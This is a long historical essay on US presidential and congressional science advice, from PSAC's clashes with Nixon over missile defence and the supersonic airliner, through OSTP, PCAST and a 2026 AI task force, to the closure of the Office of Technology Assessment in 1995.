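The treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002. He approved a new defence system the same year. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and officials wanted protection against the much smaller threat they feared from countries such as North Korea. The advisers' view of missile defence against a large arsenal was still not clearly wrong, but it was no longer enough to settle whether to build a defence.

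### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to funding a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger aircraft that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing the Concorde, and he did not want America to fall behind. An aircraft at such speeds trails a shock wave, which people along a strip tens of miles wide hear as a loud bang, or sonic boom. Kennedy's plan called for a 350,000-pound aircraft whose boom, when it was cruising, would raise the air pressure on the ground by no more than 1.5 pounds per square foot.

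By 1969 Boeing's design weighed 750,000 pounds, and its boom would be 2 pounds per square foot when the plane cruised and 3.5 when it accelerated. Kennedy's plan had compared a boom of 2.5 to close-range thunder or an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had tested the public's tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. These averaged only 1.3 pounds per square foot. Of the residents it polled, 73 per cent thought they could learn to live with them, but more than 15,000 people complained.

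*The Supersonic Transport*, a case history sympathetic to the aircraft's critics, describes two reviews of the project that Nixon ordered when he took office. A committee of senior officials, including DuBridge, doubted that the aircraft could make money and expected many people to find the noise intolerable. A panel of outside experts led by Garwin, who was again a member of PSAC, recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that he would go ahead anyway, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. The White House kept Garwin's report secret.

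Officials then gave Congress a misleading account of the advice. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Henry Reuss, a Democratic congressman who wanted to see the report, that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical of the programme. DuBridge had opposed the programme a year earlier. When another congressman asked about his change of mind, he replied that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision. William Magruder, who ran the programme at the Transportation Department, assured Congress there was no evidence of likely significant environmental harm. He said the government's scientific advisers agreed, although the officials' own environmental panel had found the opposite.

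DuBridge had also mentioned Garwin's report in public, and several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He explained how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed Boeing's contract each time the company missed a target. He also said that an SST would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. The SST's noise level was 125 decibels, on a scale adjusted for human hearing, and the limit for new jumbo jets was 108. Every ten decibels represents a tenfold increase in sound power, so the 17-decibel difference is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress.

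In 1970 the House approved money for the SST by 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Four months later both houses agreed to end the programme, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

Garwin's report could not have swayed these votes directly, because Congress had still not seen it. Gary Soucie, executive director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and an official of the Sierra Club had sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Office of Science and Technology (OST), which held the report, was part of the president's staff and not an agency covered by the Act. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Soucie v. David* on 13 April 1971, after Congress had ended the programme.

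The court reasoned that OST was an agency because, besides advising the president, it evaluated federal research programmes, a job it had inherited from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research. The report was therefore an agency record. ELR's *Soucie v. David* (1971), a summary in an environmental law journal, explains that the court sent the case back for a decision on whether one of the Act's exemptions applied, without ordering publication. The government had not expressly claimed executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. By August it had released the report, which made the case moot, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

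Garwin's testimony probably mattered more than his secret advice, but other opponents mattered at least as much. William Shurcliff, who had helped administer wartime research, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He ran it in his spare time, using only public information. *The Supersonic Transport* gives him more credit than it gives anyone else for keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the United States. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, also opposed the aircraft. The economy was weak, the environment had become a major issue in an election year, and many members of Congress preferred to spend the money on other things.

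### Confidential advisers who dissent in public

Kistiakowsky recalled that in the 1950s hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about national security. PSAC fought the Pentagon's proposals hard, but in private. Kistiakowsky first testified in public in 1963, when the Kennedy administration asked him to support the test ban treaty. He had some qualms but agreed, and nobody in the White House objected to an adviser speaking publicly for the government's side.

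A president has good reasons to want advisers to keep quiet in public. He may stop asking awkward questions if the answers could later appear in a hostile speech. He must also weigh matters such as diplomacy and jobs, on which a physicist has no special authority. Foster similarly told senators that they should find a way to exclude political factors when asking for a scientist's opinion.

But the Nixon administration applied the rule only when it helped. In 1969 it asked PSAC members, almost all of whom opposed Safeguard, to keep their views confidential. It then offered the Senate one of the committee's few supporters of the system, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, as a witness, though even he backed only a very limited deployment. When senators asked which independent scientists the Pentagon had consulted, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later,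 Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise.

The Pentagon did much the same in 1970. Foster told senators that a committee including Drell and another physicist, Marvin Goldberger, had found that Safeguard would do the job the Defense Department wanted. Both men wrote to the Senate to deny endorsing it. Goldberger then testified that the system was "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any angle. The committee's report, when the Pentagon released it, showed that the members thought Minuteman could be defended more cost-effectively and had not agreed on whether Safeguard could stop a Chinese attack.

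If the advisers in these cases had stayed silent, Congress would have had a false account of their opinions. Drell and Goldberger had a strong justification for correcting it, since officials had used their names to support a claim they rejected. Garwin's campaign is harder to defend on that ground alone. He too had reason to object to the White House's description of his report, but he then lobbied against a programme on which he had advised the president in confidence. Congress had little technical expertise of its own at the time, so without witnesses like him it would have depended on the departments that wanted the money.

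The White House did not distinguish carefully between these cases, or between current and former members. Many of the most prominent critics had already left PSAC, so Nixon could not dismiss them. Simmons writes that Johnson and Nixon identified the science advisers with the scientific community as a whole. The committee's current members could therefore lose their posts because of what former members had said.

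### From the last meeting to the legal end

DuBridge left in 1970. His successor, Edward David of Bell Laboratories, was more obliging. He campaigned for the SST and organised a statement supporting it that 34 other scientists and engineers signed. He also told researchers to stop expecting their budgets to grow by 15 per cent a year, but none of this repaired relations with the White House.

In the autumn of 1972, PSAC met to discuss how to get on better with the president. Guy Stever, director of the NSF, arrived late and found the members leaving. Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." Simmons dates Nixon's decision to the weeks after his re-election.

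David resigned on 3 January 1973. On 12 January George Shultz, the treasury secretary and a close adviser to Nixon, told Stever that the president would also abolish OST and transfer many of its functions to the NSF. Nixon announced this on 26 January by sending Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973). The plan took effect on 1 July. On 10 July the administration made Stever science adviser while he continued to run the NSF.

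Historians can therefore date the abolition to either January or July 1973, but July is really the date for OST. The plan abolished OST, which had a legal basis in an earlier reorganization plan, but did not mention PSAC. Presidents had created PSAC on their own authority, so Nixon could end it without asking Congress. Stever was already describing it as disbanded when he met Nixon's aides in mid-January. The White House's *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus* (1975), a memo from Vice-President Rockefeller to President Ford, gives July 1973 for both bodies.

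Congress had 60 days to respond to the plan. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 26 February, but Congress let the plan through. Stever was almost shocked by how little Congress said. One congressman told him that the president could presumably organise his White House any way he wanted.

By the time the members lost their posts, their side had won both arguments. Congress had cancelled the SST almost two years earlier, and the missile treaty was eight months old.

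### Explanations for the abolition

Nixon's official reason was efficiency. In his message to Congress he argued that his personal staff should set policy and leave departments to run programmes. When PSAC moved into the White House after Sputnik, few departments had strong scientific staffs. By 1973 almost all did, partly because PSAC and OST had encouraged it. The NSF had also gained experience of applied research, and its founding law had given it the job of evaluating government science. Most of the NSF's board welcomed the change.

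The plan was also part of a broader cut that abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness, the National Aeronautics and Space Council and a council on civil defence, none of which had led opposition to the administration over missiles. The broader cut explains the end of OST fairly well, but it is a much less convincing explanation for PSAC, a part-time committee that cost little. Nixon put the savings from closing OST and the space council at just over $2 million a year. When Stever told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the government still needed something like PSAC, they said it was "not in the cards". Stever recalls that people in the White House could not bear even to hear the committee's name.

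Another complaint was that the scientists had become lobbyists for science. Rockefeller's memo accused OST of acting as a "special pleader" for researchers and said it had often become the president's critic. There is some truth in this. When Nixon's aides asked for new technological projects with quick benefits in 1971, OST mainly proposed spending more on existing ones. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former member of the science adviser's staff, and Harvey Brooks, a former PSAC member, made a related criticism in the journal *Science* in 1975. They wrote that PSAC or OST had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s and recommended research on it, but had rarely explained to politicians why it mattered to them.

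But lobbying is a poor explanation for the quarrel with Nixon. In the two disputes that did the most damage, the scientists wanted the government to spend less on advanced technology. They were not especially successful lobbyists either, since federal support for basic research fell by about a fifth in real terms between 1967 and 1975.

PSAC had also lost its special position on defence. Under Eisenhower it was almost the only source of national security expertise in the White House. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, built up a much larger staff. Skolnikoff and Brooks write that Bundy and his successors were never fully comfortable with PSAC and increasingly reduced its influence. By 1970 Kissinger had analysts such as Lynn who could find the flaws in a Pentagon plan and keep their doubts secret. In his 1973 message Nixon said he would rely mainly on the Defense Department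 for advice on military technology.

These analysts made PSAC easier to do without but did not fully replace it. Lynn used the findings of Drell's panel to question the case for Safeguard. The Defense Department was an obvious source of technical knowledge but a poor judge of its own projects. Skolnikoff and Brooks thought the NSF would struggle to take over PSAC's role, because a small agency could not make larger ones provide accurate information about their programmes.

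The remaining explanation is that Nixon was punishing dissent. Stever says that people always gave the public attacks on missile defence and the SST as the immediate reason, but he thinks this is too simple because hostility had been building for years. Simmons thinks the SST fight did the most harm. The timing is weak evidence against revenge as the only motive, since Nixon waited more than three years after the Senate's tied vote on Safeguard and more than a year after losing the SST. But he was facing re-election, so he had reason to put off another public fight with scientists.

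Dissent is still the best explanation for why Nixon's aides refused to replace PSAC in any form. The growth of other expert staffs helps explain why he thought he could manage without it, and the general cut gave him a convenient occasion to abolish it. Johnson also resented the scientists but kept the committee, and in his time the advisers made most of their case against missile defence in private.

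## White House science advice restored by law, 1976 to 2026

After Nixon closed the White House science offices in 1973, Guy Stever of the National Science Foundation (NSF) took over most of their civilian work, and the National Security Council took over the defence work. Stever also became chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated research across government. The NSF supplied the money and staff for his extra duties.

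### The campaign for a new science office

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics opened an inquiry into federal science policy in July 1973, the month the new arrangement took effect. It was also worried about money, noting in *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974) that research and development had fallen from 12.6 per cent of federal spending in 1965 to 6.5 per cent in 1974. The committee expected its inquiry to last until mid-1975.

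By June 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of leading scientists that advises the government, had proposed that Congress create a science council in the White House. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, led the committee. The president would choose the council's members, the Senate would confirm them, and 25 or 30 professional staff would support them.

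Killian made his case for the change in letters filed with Whitehead (1974), a memo by an aide to President Ford. He told the House committee that the existing arrangement was "inherently unsatisfactory". Stever already had a full-time job running the NSF and was short of senior staff. As science adviser, he reported to the treasury secretary and had no role in defence. Killian was particularly worried about expensive new weapons, because the president needed them judged by scientists with no stake in the rivalries between the armed services. He also opposed moving the advisers into the president's budget office, where he thought it would be hard to recruit good scientists.

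As vice-president, Ford had told Killian and the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that he would recommend signing a bill of this kind. He became president in August 1974, when Nixon resigned. That month Whitehead warned that relations with scientists had become "a bit strained since we did away with the Science Adviser". Whitehead also wanted Ford to hear from more than the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment". Handler and Killian urged the White House not to wait for Congress, but Ford chose to restore the office by statute and signed the act on 11 May 1976.

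### What the 1976 act created

The act created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the Executive Office of the President. The president nominates its director and up to four associate directors, and the Senate confirms them. The director advises on science in fields from the economy to national security, so the act restored the defence role that Stever had lacked. The director also helps the budget office review research spending but has no authority over that office or any department.

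Although Congress can require the director to testify, it cannot make the president listen to the director's advice. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president can still appoint a separate science assistant and rely on that person instead.

The act also set up a committee of outside scientists, the closest successor to PSAC, which lasted less than two years. President Carter submitted a reorganization plan for his executive office in 1977 and abolished the committee by executive order in 1978. Nixon had abolished the old science office with the same kind of plan. Congress had given presidents this power to reorganize the executive branch, subject to its veto, but let it lapse in 1984. A president would therefore need a new law to abolish OSTP today.

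Carter kept OSTP itself. A new president can staff such an office with his own people, so he has less reason to close it than to close an inherited committee.

### Directors and vacancies

Since the act passed, control of the White House has changed party eight times. OSTP has survived every change, and no director has.

| Change of party | Director who left | Next confirmed director |
|---|---|---|
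| 1977 | Guy Stever | Frank Press, 1977 |
| 1981 | Frank Press | George Keyworth, 1981 |
| 1993 | Allan Bromley | John Gibbons, 1993 |
| 2001 | Neal Lane | John Marburger, 2001 |
| 2009 | John Marburger | John Holdren, 2009 |
| 2017 | John Holdren | Kelvin Droegemeier, 2019 |
| 2021 | Kelvin Droegemeier | Eric Lander, 2021 |
| 2025 | Arati Prabhakar | Michael Kratsios, 2025 |

Directors are political appointees with less secure posts than PSAC's part-time members had, so their departures are weak evidence of how presidents regarded their advice. William Graham, Reagan's second director, left in 1989 even though the new president, George H. W. Bush, had been Reagan's vice-president.

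Holdren, a physicist, was director for all eight years of the Obama administration, and Marburger served nearly as long under George W. Bush, but Holdren had higher standing. Obama made him an assistant to the president, gave him a seat on the National Economic Council and had him attend the National Security Council when science was on the agenda. Bush gave Marburger only the statutory title of director.

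Holdren's office was still vulnerable to Congress, which cut its budget substantially in 2012. Its funding fell from $7.0 million in fiscal year 2010 to $4.5 million in 2012, although part of the drop may reflect the transfer of one advisory council's costs to the Energy Department.

The longest vacancy began when Holdren left in January 2017. Trump did not nominate a successor until the summer of 2018, and Droegemeier, a meteorologist, took office in January 2019. OSTP kept working under an acting director, but with far fewer people. Near the end of Obama's presidency, it had about 70 fellows and staff on loan from other organisations, besides its own employees. In July 2017 it had 36 people in total. When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he had no science adviser.

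President Biden, by contrast, put the director in his cabinet. His first choice, the geneticist Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022 after complaints about how he treated staff. Prabhakar, an engineer, replaced him that autumn.

The office's survival did not protect the policies it had worked on. In April 2024 Prabhakar told a meeting of outside advisers how White House work on AI had led to Biden's executive order of October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. OSTP then led the writing of his AI Action Plan and is responsible for overseeing it, according to the House Science Committee (2026). OSTP's director, Kratsios, had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, lost that position when the presidency changed parties, and returned to a better one when it changed again.

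### Reagan's missile-defence announcement

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced on television that the United States would look for a defence against nuclear missiles, and he asked scientists to make such weapons "impotent and obsolete". A small group of national security staff had prepared the proposal in secret. Keyworth, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had directed OSTP for almost two years but learned of the proposal only days before the speech. He had doubts at first, then decided to support it and helped with the wording.

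Reagan had no outside science committee of his own. Keyworth had set up a White House Science Council in 1982, but it reported to Keyworth and did not formally review the proposal before the speech. The plan was far more ambitious than Nixon's Safeguard system and raised many of the same technical questions. Nixon had his advisers' objections to consider, whereas in 1983 the office that Congress had created to give such advice had almost no time to form an opinion.

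Earlier consultation might not have changed Reagan's mind. He had wanted a missile defence for years, and the military chiefs had encouraged him in February. He was announcing only research, so experts could still study whether a system would work. Panels did so for the Defense Department later that year, and Congress went on to order studies from its Office of Technology Assessment. But by then the president had committed himself in public, and officials who served him had a strong reason to defend the idea.

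Keyworth was one of them, and he remained in his post until 1985. In 1981 he told a meeting of scientists that nothing required OSTP or its director to represent them as a constituency. That was a fair reading of the job, and it spared him the complaint about lobbying for science that Nixon's aides had made. It also let him keep his post and his good relations with the president despite having little influence on the largest technical decision of his tenure.

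Other directors did argue for their views inside the White House. Press, for example, opposed another office's proposal to subsidise solar power under Carter.

### A council that each president re-creates

After Carter abolished the statutory committee, no outside science committee advised the president directly until 1990, when George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). He held its first meeting at Camp David and took part in others. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush met its members only occasionally and briefly.

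Both men nevertheless kept the council, as did Obama. Each issued his own executive order and appointed his own members. Clinton changed "Council" in the name to "Committee", and Bush changed it back. In 2017 the Energy Department, which paid for PCAST, told Congress that the council had dissolved, although Obama's order had not yet expired. Trump re-created it in 2019, Biden in 2021, and Trump again in January 2025.

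Presidents may keep PCAST partly because it is convenient. It has usually cost less than $1 million a year, and it also acts as two advisory committees that Congress created, on computing and nanotechnology. Its name also carries some prestige, but none of these advantages protects its members.

PCAST is also less independent than most federal advisory committees, because Obama's order made the president's science assistant one of its chairs. A committee that includes a White House official may be more likely to get advice to the president in a form he can use, but it is also less likely to tell him that his policy is wrong.

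In April 2024 PCAST's chairs were Prabhakar, Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to its minutes (PCAST, 2025). They met to consider a report on how AI could speed up scientific research. Trump's second council has two chairs, Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI.

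### The members appointed in March 2026

Trump appointed the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, fourteen months after he re-created the council. Seven are current or former heads or founders of large technology companies:

- Sergey Brin of Google's parent company, Alphabet
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Lisa Su of AMD
- Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle

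Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg are investors. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. The only academic is the physicist John Martinis, a Nobel laureate who also co-founded a quantum computing company.

R&D World (2026) reports that all 13 have a financial stake in AI. Some of these stakes are very large. Nearly 90 per cent of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in its last financial year came from data centres and AI, and Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. DeWitte and Mumgaard benefit indirectly, since data centres need electricity. The connection is less obvious for Martinis and for Friedberg, whose firm invests in agriculture and biotechnology, so a strict count would be a little below 13, but still most of the council.

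The official reason for choosing people who build technology is fairly general. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the members as the country's "foremost luminaries" and their purpose as "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". The choice makes sense for that purpose, because these people know what their companies can build and what slows them down, and they can act on some of their own recommendations. Industry also had seats on PSAC, and Whitehead's complaint about academic physicists was reasonable.

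The 2026 council has the opposite imbalance, which matters more when members must judge whether their own products are dangerous. A university scientist may exaggerate the need for research grants, but the grants are small compared with the fortunes of Huang or Zuckerberg. Five of the members were worth a combined $874 billion in March 2026. None of the 13 is known mainly for research on AI risk, so the council would have to get that expertise from staff or outsiders. It would then depend on interested parties for its briefings, as PSAC's missile panel did in 1969, and several members run or own the companies that would brief it on AI.

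### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk report

That question arose for the council in October 2026. On 29 September six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising internal safety checks, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Three of the six (Google, Meta and Nvidia) have a founder or chief executive on PCAST. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence".

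Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Kratsios, the statutory science adviser, is not one of the four. The force has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump can therefore close it without Congress's approval.

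The force's charter gives it 120 days and lets Trump's officials extend that term or transfer its work to an agency. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave companies mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Kupor gave a somewhat tougher account in an interview that MeriTalk reported. He said the government was considering how to check companies' safety claims itself and was not "just going to sit around and wait" for them to report.

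The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST. As Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, explains, the report will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

The study has a serious remit, which includes the risk that developers could lose control of their systems. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said Sacks would lead it. A month earlier, Sacks had said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He may be right, but he took a public position before the study began. If the report reaches the same conclusion, it will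 be hard to tell whether the evidence led him there. A recommendation that would cost the members' companies money would be more persuasive.

The report does not appear to have come out by early November 2026. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, the White House said only that Trump had commissioned it. If officials count the 120 days from the first meeting, the force's term will end on 12 February 2027.

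## The Office of Technology Assessment and its closure in 1995

In the disputes over missile defence and the supersonic airliner, Congress depended on scientists such as Garwin who chose to testify against a president's programme. In October 1972, three months before Nixon announced the end of the White House science office, Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA closed in 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it.

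### Why Congress wanted its own experts

Members of Congress had complained for a decade about their lack of scientific advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress had two support agencies, but neither specialised in science. The General Accounting Office (GAO) audited federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service answered members' questions.

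In 1967 Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, began proposing an agency for "technology assessment", which meant studying the effects of new technologies early enough for Congress to limit the harmful ones. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, traces the idea to the environmental worries of the 1960s but thinks Congress finally acted because it distrusted the executive branch. The Johnson administration had misled members about Vietnam, and Nixon's was losing credibility too. Charles Mosher, a senior Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts.

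Some critics predicted an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry. Peter Drucker, a writer on management, expected a fiasco because he thought nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology. Others suggested giving the work to GAO or the Congressional Research Service, perhaps at a lower cost, and opponents used the same argument in 1995.

### How the office worked

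The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, so the majority party in Congress could not outvote the minority on the board. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House every two years. The board appointed a director for up to six years but could dismiss him sooner. He sat on the board without a vote.

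The office could start a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) explains that this rule protected the office from a flood of requests. The rule also left most members of Congress with no direct dealings with the office.

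The staff relied heavily on contractors and panels of outside experts, who joined a study early and helped define its question. Other experts reviewed the draft. The finished report went to the committee and normally to the public. It set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one.

Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that this format suited Congress because many members would rather see the arguments for each option and decide for themselves. The National Academies, which also advise the government on science, generally try instead to reach a consensus on what Congress should do.

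### From request to report

A study of explosives shows the method in practice. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, to commercial explosives. After a bombing, investigators could in theory recover the markers from the debris and trace the explosive to its buyer. Manufacturers said the scheme would be expensive and would not work. Police forces, airport safety officials and weapons engineers also had relevant knowledge, and many of them wanted a particular outcome.

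Lawmakers asked the office to sort out these claims. Its staff did little original research, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office. They collected existing evidence on whether taggants would survive an explosion, whether they would help the police and what they would cost. They concluded that taggants could help investigators, but raised doubts about the safety of adding them to explosives and the cost of a tracing system. Their report described Congress's options and the drawbacks of each.

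Congress decided against requiring taggants. The manufacturers were lobbying hard and might have won without the report, but because of it, members no longer had to rely on the industry for answers to the technical questions.

### Size and reputation

The office produced about 750 publications by the Congressional Research Service's count, which includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* puts the total at nearly 800. In 1994 the office issued 51 reports, and its staff testified to congressional committees 38 times.

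Counts of its staff differ more widely. Congress capped the office at 143 employees from fiscal year 1985 to fiscal year 1995. But *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, gives 190 employees, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* says the closure eliminated 200 jobs. The counts probably differ because federal budget documents began to include contractors in about 1992, when the reported figure jumped to 193.

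AIP puts the OTA's final full-year budget at $21.97 million. The Congressional Research Service gives $21.3 million, because Congress took back $0.7 million during the year. Either figure is less than one per cent of the $2.4 billion that Congress was then spending on itself. The much higher peak of $35 million in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) is the 1992 budget in 2019 prices.

The office had a good reputation among the people who used it. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called it "very" useful and nobody called it "not useful". In the early 1990s, a study by two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

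### The polygraph report

In March 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that let government agencies require employees to take polygraph (lie detector) tests during investigations of leaked secrets. Jack Brooks, the Democratic chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the tests worked. They limited the question to scientific validity, leaving out ethics and law. The office's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out that November, eight months after the directive.

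A polygraph records physical signs of stress, and the office concluded that the test could not reliably show whether lying or some other anxiety had caused them. NCJRS (1983), a federal library's abstract of the study, reports some evidence that the test helped in investigating specific crimes, but the research did not support using it to screen staff for security. The report therefore weakened the case for routine screening more than the case for Reagan's original directive, which covered investigations of particular leaks.

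Congress temporarily blocked the administration's plans while it considered the evidence. It drew on the report again a few years later, when it debated private companies' use of polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which is still in force, generally stops private employers from requiring the tests.

The evidence that the office influenced the temporary block is fairly strong. Congress asked a narrow question, received an unfavourable answer and acted on it soon afterwards. The link to the 1988 act is weaker. The report was about federal employees, but the act exempts the government and covers private companies, which the office had not studied. The report's findings probably helped the bill's supporters, who would have had objections based on fairness and privacy even without them.

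### The missile-defence reports

The office's work on missile defence made it powerful enemies. In 1984, a year after Reagan announced his search for a defence against nuclear missiles, it published a study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the study the same year. It cited experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who questioned Carter's technical accuracy, and it accused the office of disclosing highly sensitive information. It also claimed at least one division of the office had put discrediting Reagan's programme ahead of balanced analysis. John Gibbons, the office's director, asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw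 it, though Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

Heritage criticised the office but, in the same paper, praised its independence and found its quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. Senator Jesse Helms was much harsher, and in 1988 called the office's missile-defence work "pernicious and distorted" and most of its other reports useless or irrelevant.

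Congress kept funding missile defence research, so the office did not stop the programme. But the United States never built the shield that Reagan described. This is consistent with Carter's judgement, although the cost and the end of the Cold War were also reasons not to build it.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked for the office, told Duffany that its prominent missile-defence work was part of the reason it got into trouble. This is hard to verify, because Helms made his attack seven years before the closure, and the senator who led the campaign to close the office said he had no complaint about the quality of its work.

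### Early critics and a new majority

The charge of duplication first came from a Democrat, Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the office. In 1979 he said that colleagues kept telling him its studies repeated other agencies' work. He had also heard that the studies were mediocre and mostly sat unused in a warehouse. A year later the journalist Donald Lambro claimed in his book *Fat City* that many of the office's studies dealt with the special concerns of Senator Edward Kennedy and supported his views.

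The office survived these complaints and two changes of majority in the Senate, which Republicans won in 1980 and lost in 1986. Democrats held the House throughout, so Republicans did not control both chambers until after the November 1994 elections.

The new leaders had promised to shrink the government and planned to start by cutting $200 million from Congress's own budget. Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, held Sasser's old post as chairman of the funding subcommittee, and by March 1995 he had said he intended to end the office's funding. In February, *Congressional Quarterly* had called the office "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it, according to AIP. The House had not formally appointed its half of the office's board.

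Two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, joined Kennedy in defending the office at a hearing on 26 May. According to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), Mack replied that the office did good work, but he objected that others did some of the same research and that some of its subjects had little to do with technology. Roger Herdman, the director, offered to accept a smaller budget. On 8 June the House subcommittee that handled the spending bill voted to eliminate the office anyway.

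### The votes of 1995

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and long-standing member of the office's board, led the attempt to save it. When the bill reached the House floor in June, Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring the money. Houghton offered a compromise that would have cut the office's budget to $15 million, eliminated 50 of its 190 jobs and moved it into the Congressional Research Service.

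The House first adopted Houghton's version of the amendment to save the office, 228 to 201. A second vote, on whether to add the amendment to the bill, failed 213 to 214. Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two Democrats who were still trying to vote, and there was an uproar in the chamber, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again.

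The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) contains the debate before the new vote on 22 June. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, said that the amendment to rescue the office would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and prevent it from cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings. He urged members to support the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, who he said strongly opposed the amendment. The House approved it by 220 to 204, with the support of about 30 Republicans and almost all the Democrats who voted.

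On 20 July the Senate rejected a similar attempt to save the office by 54 votes to 45, even though Hatch and another senior Republican, Ted Stevens, were among its sponsors (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995)). A committee from both chambers then met to settle the differences between the two bills, and on 27 July the House's negotiators agreed to close the office. Houghton's amendment had passed the House but was left out of the final law, so the Congressional Research Service's history is only partly right to say that it did not pass.

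Members could now only accept or reject the whole bill, which also funded the rest of Congress. The Senate gave it final approval in September by 94 votes to 4 (Los Angeles Times (1995)). President Clinton vetoed this version because Congress had not finished the other spending bills. On 19 November he signed a replacement that also closed the office.

By then the office had shut, on 30 September. Its staff had spent the summer finishing as many studies as they could, and Herdman expected to publish 60 to 65 that year. They had to abandon several, including one on protecting against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

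Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for the office, its board and its director. It could therefore reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board, without passing a new founding law. The act protected the office from being abolished by a president, but it did not stop Congress from closing it in 1995.

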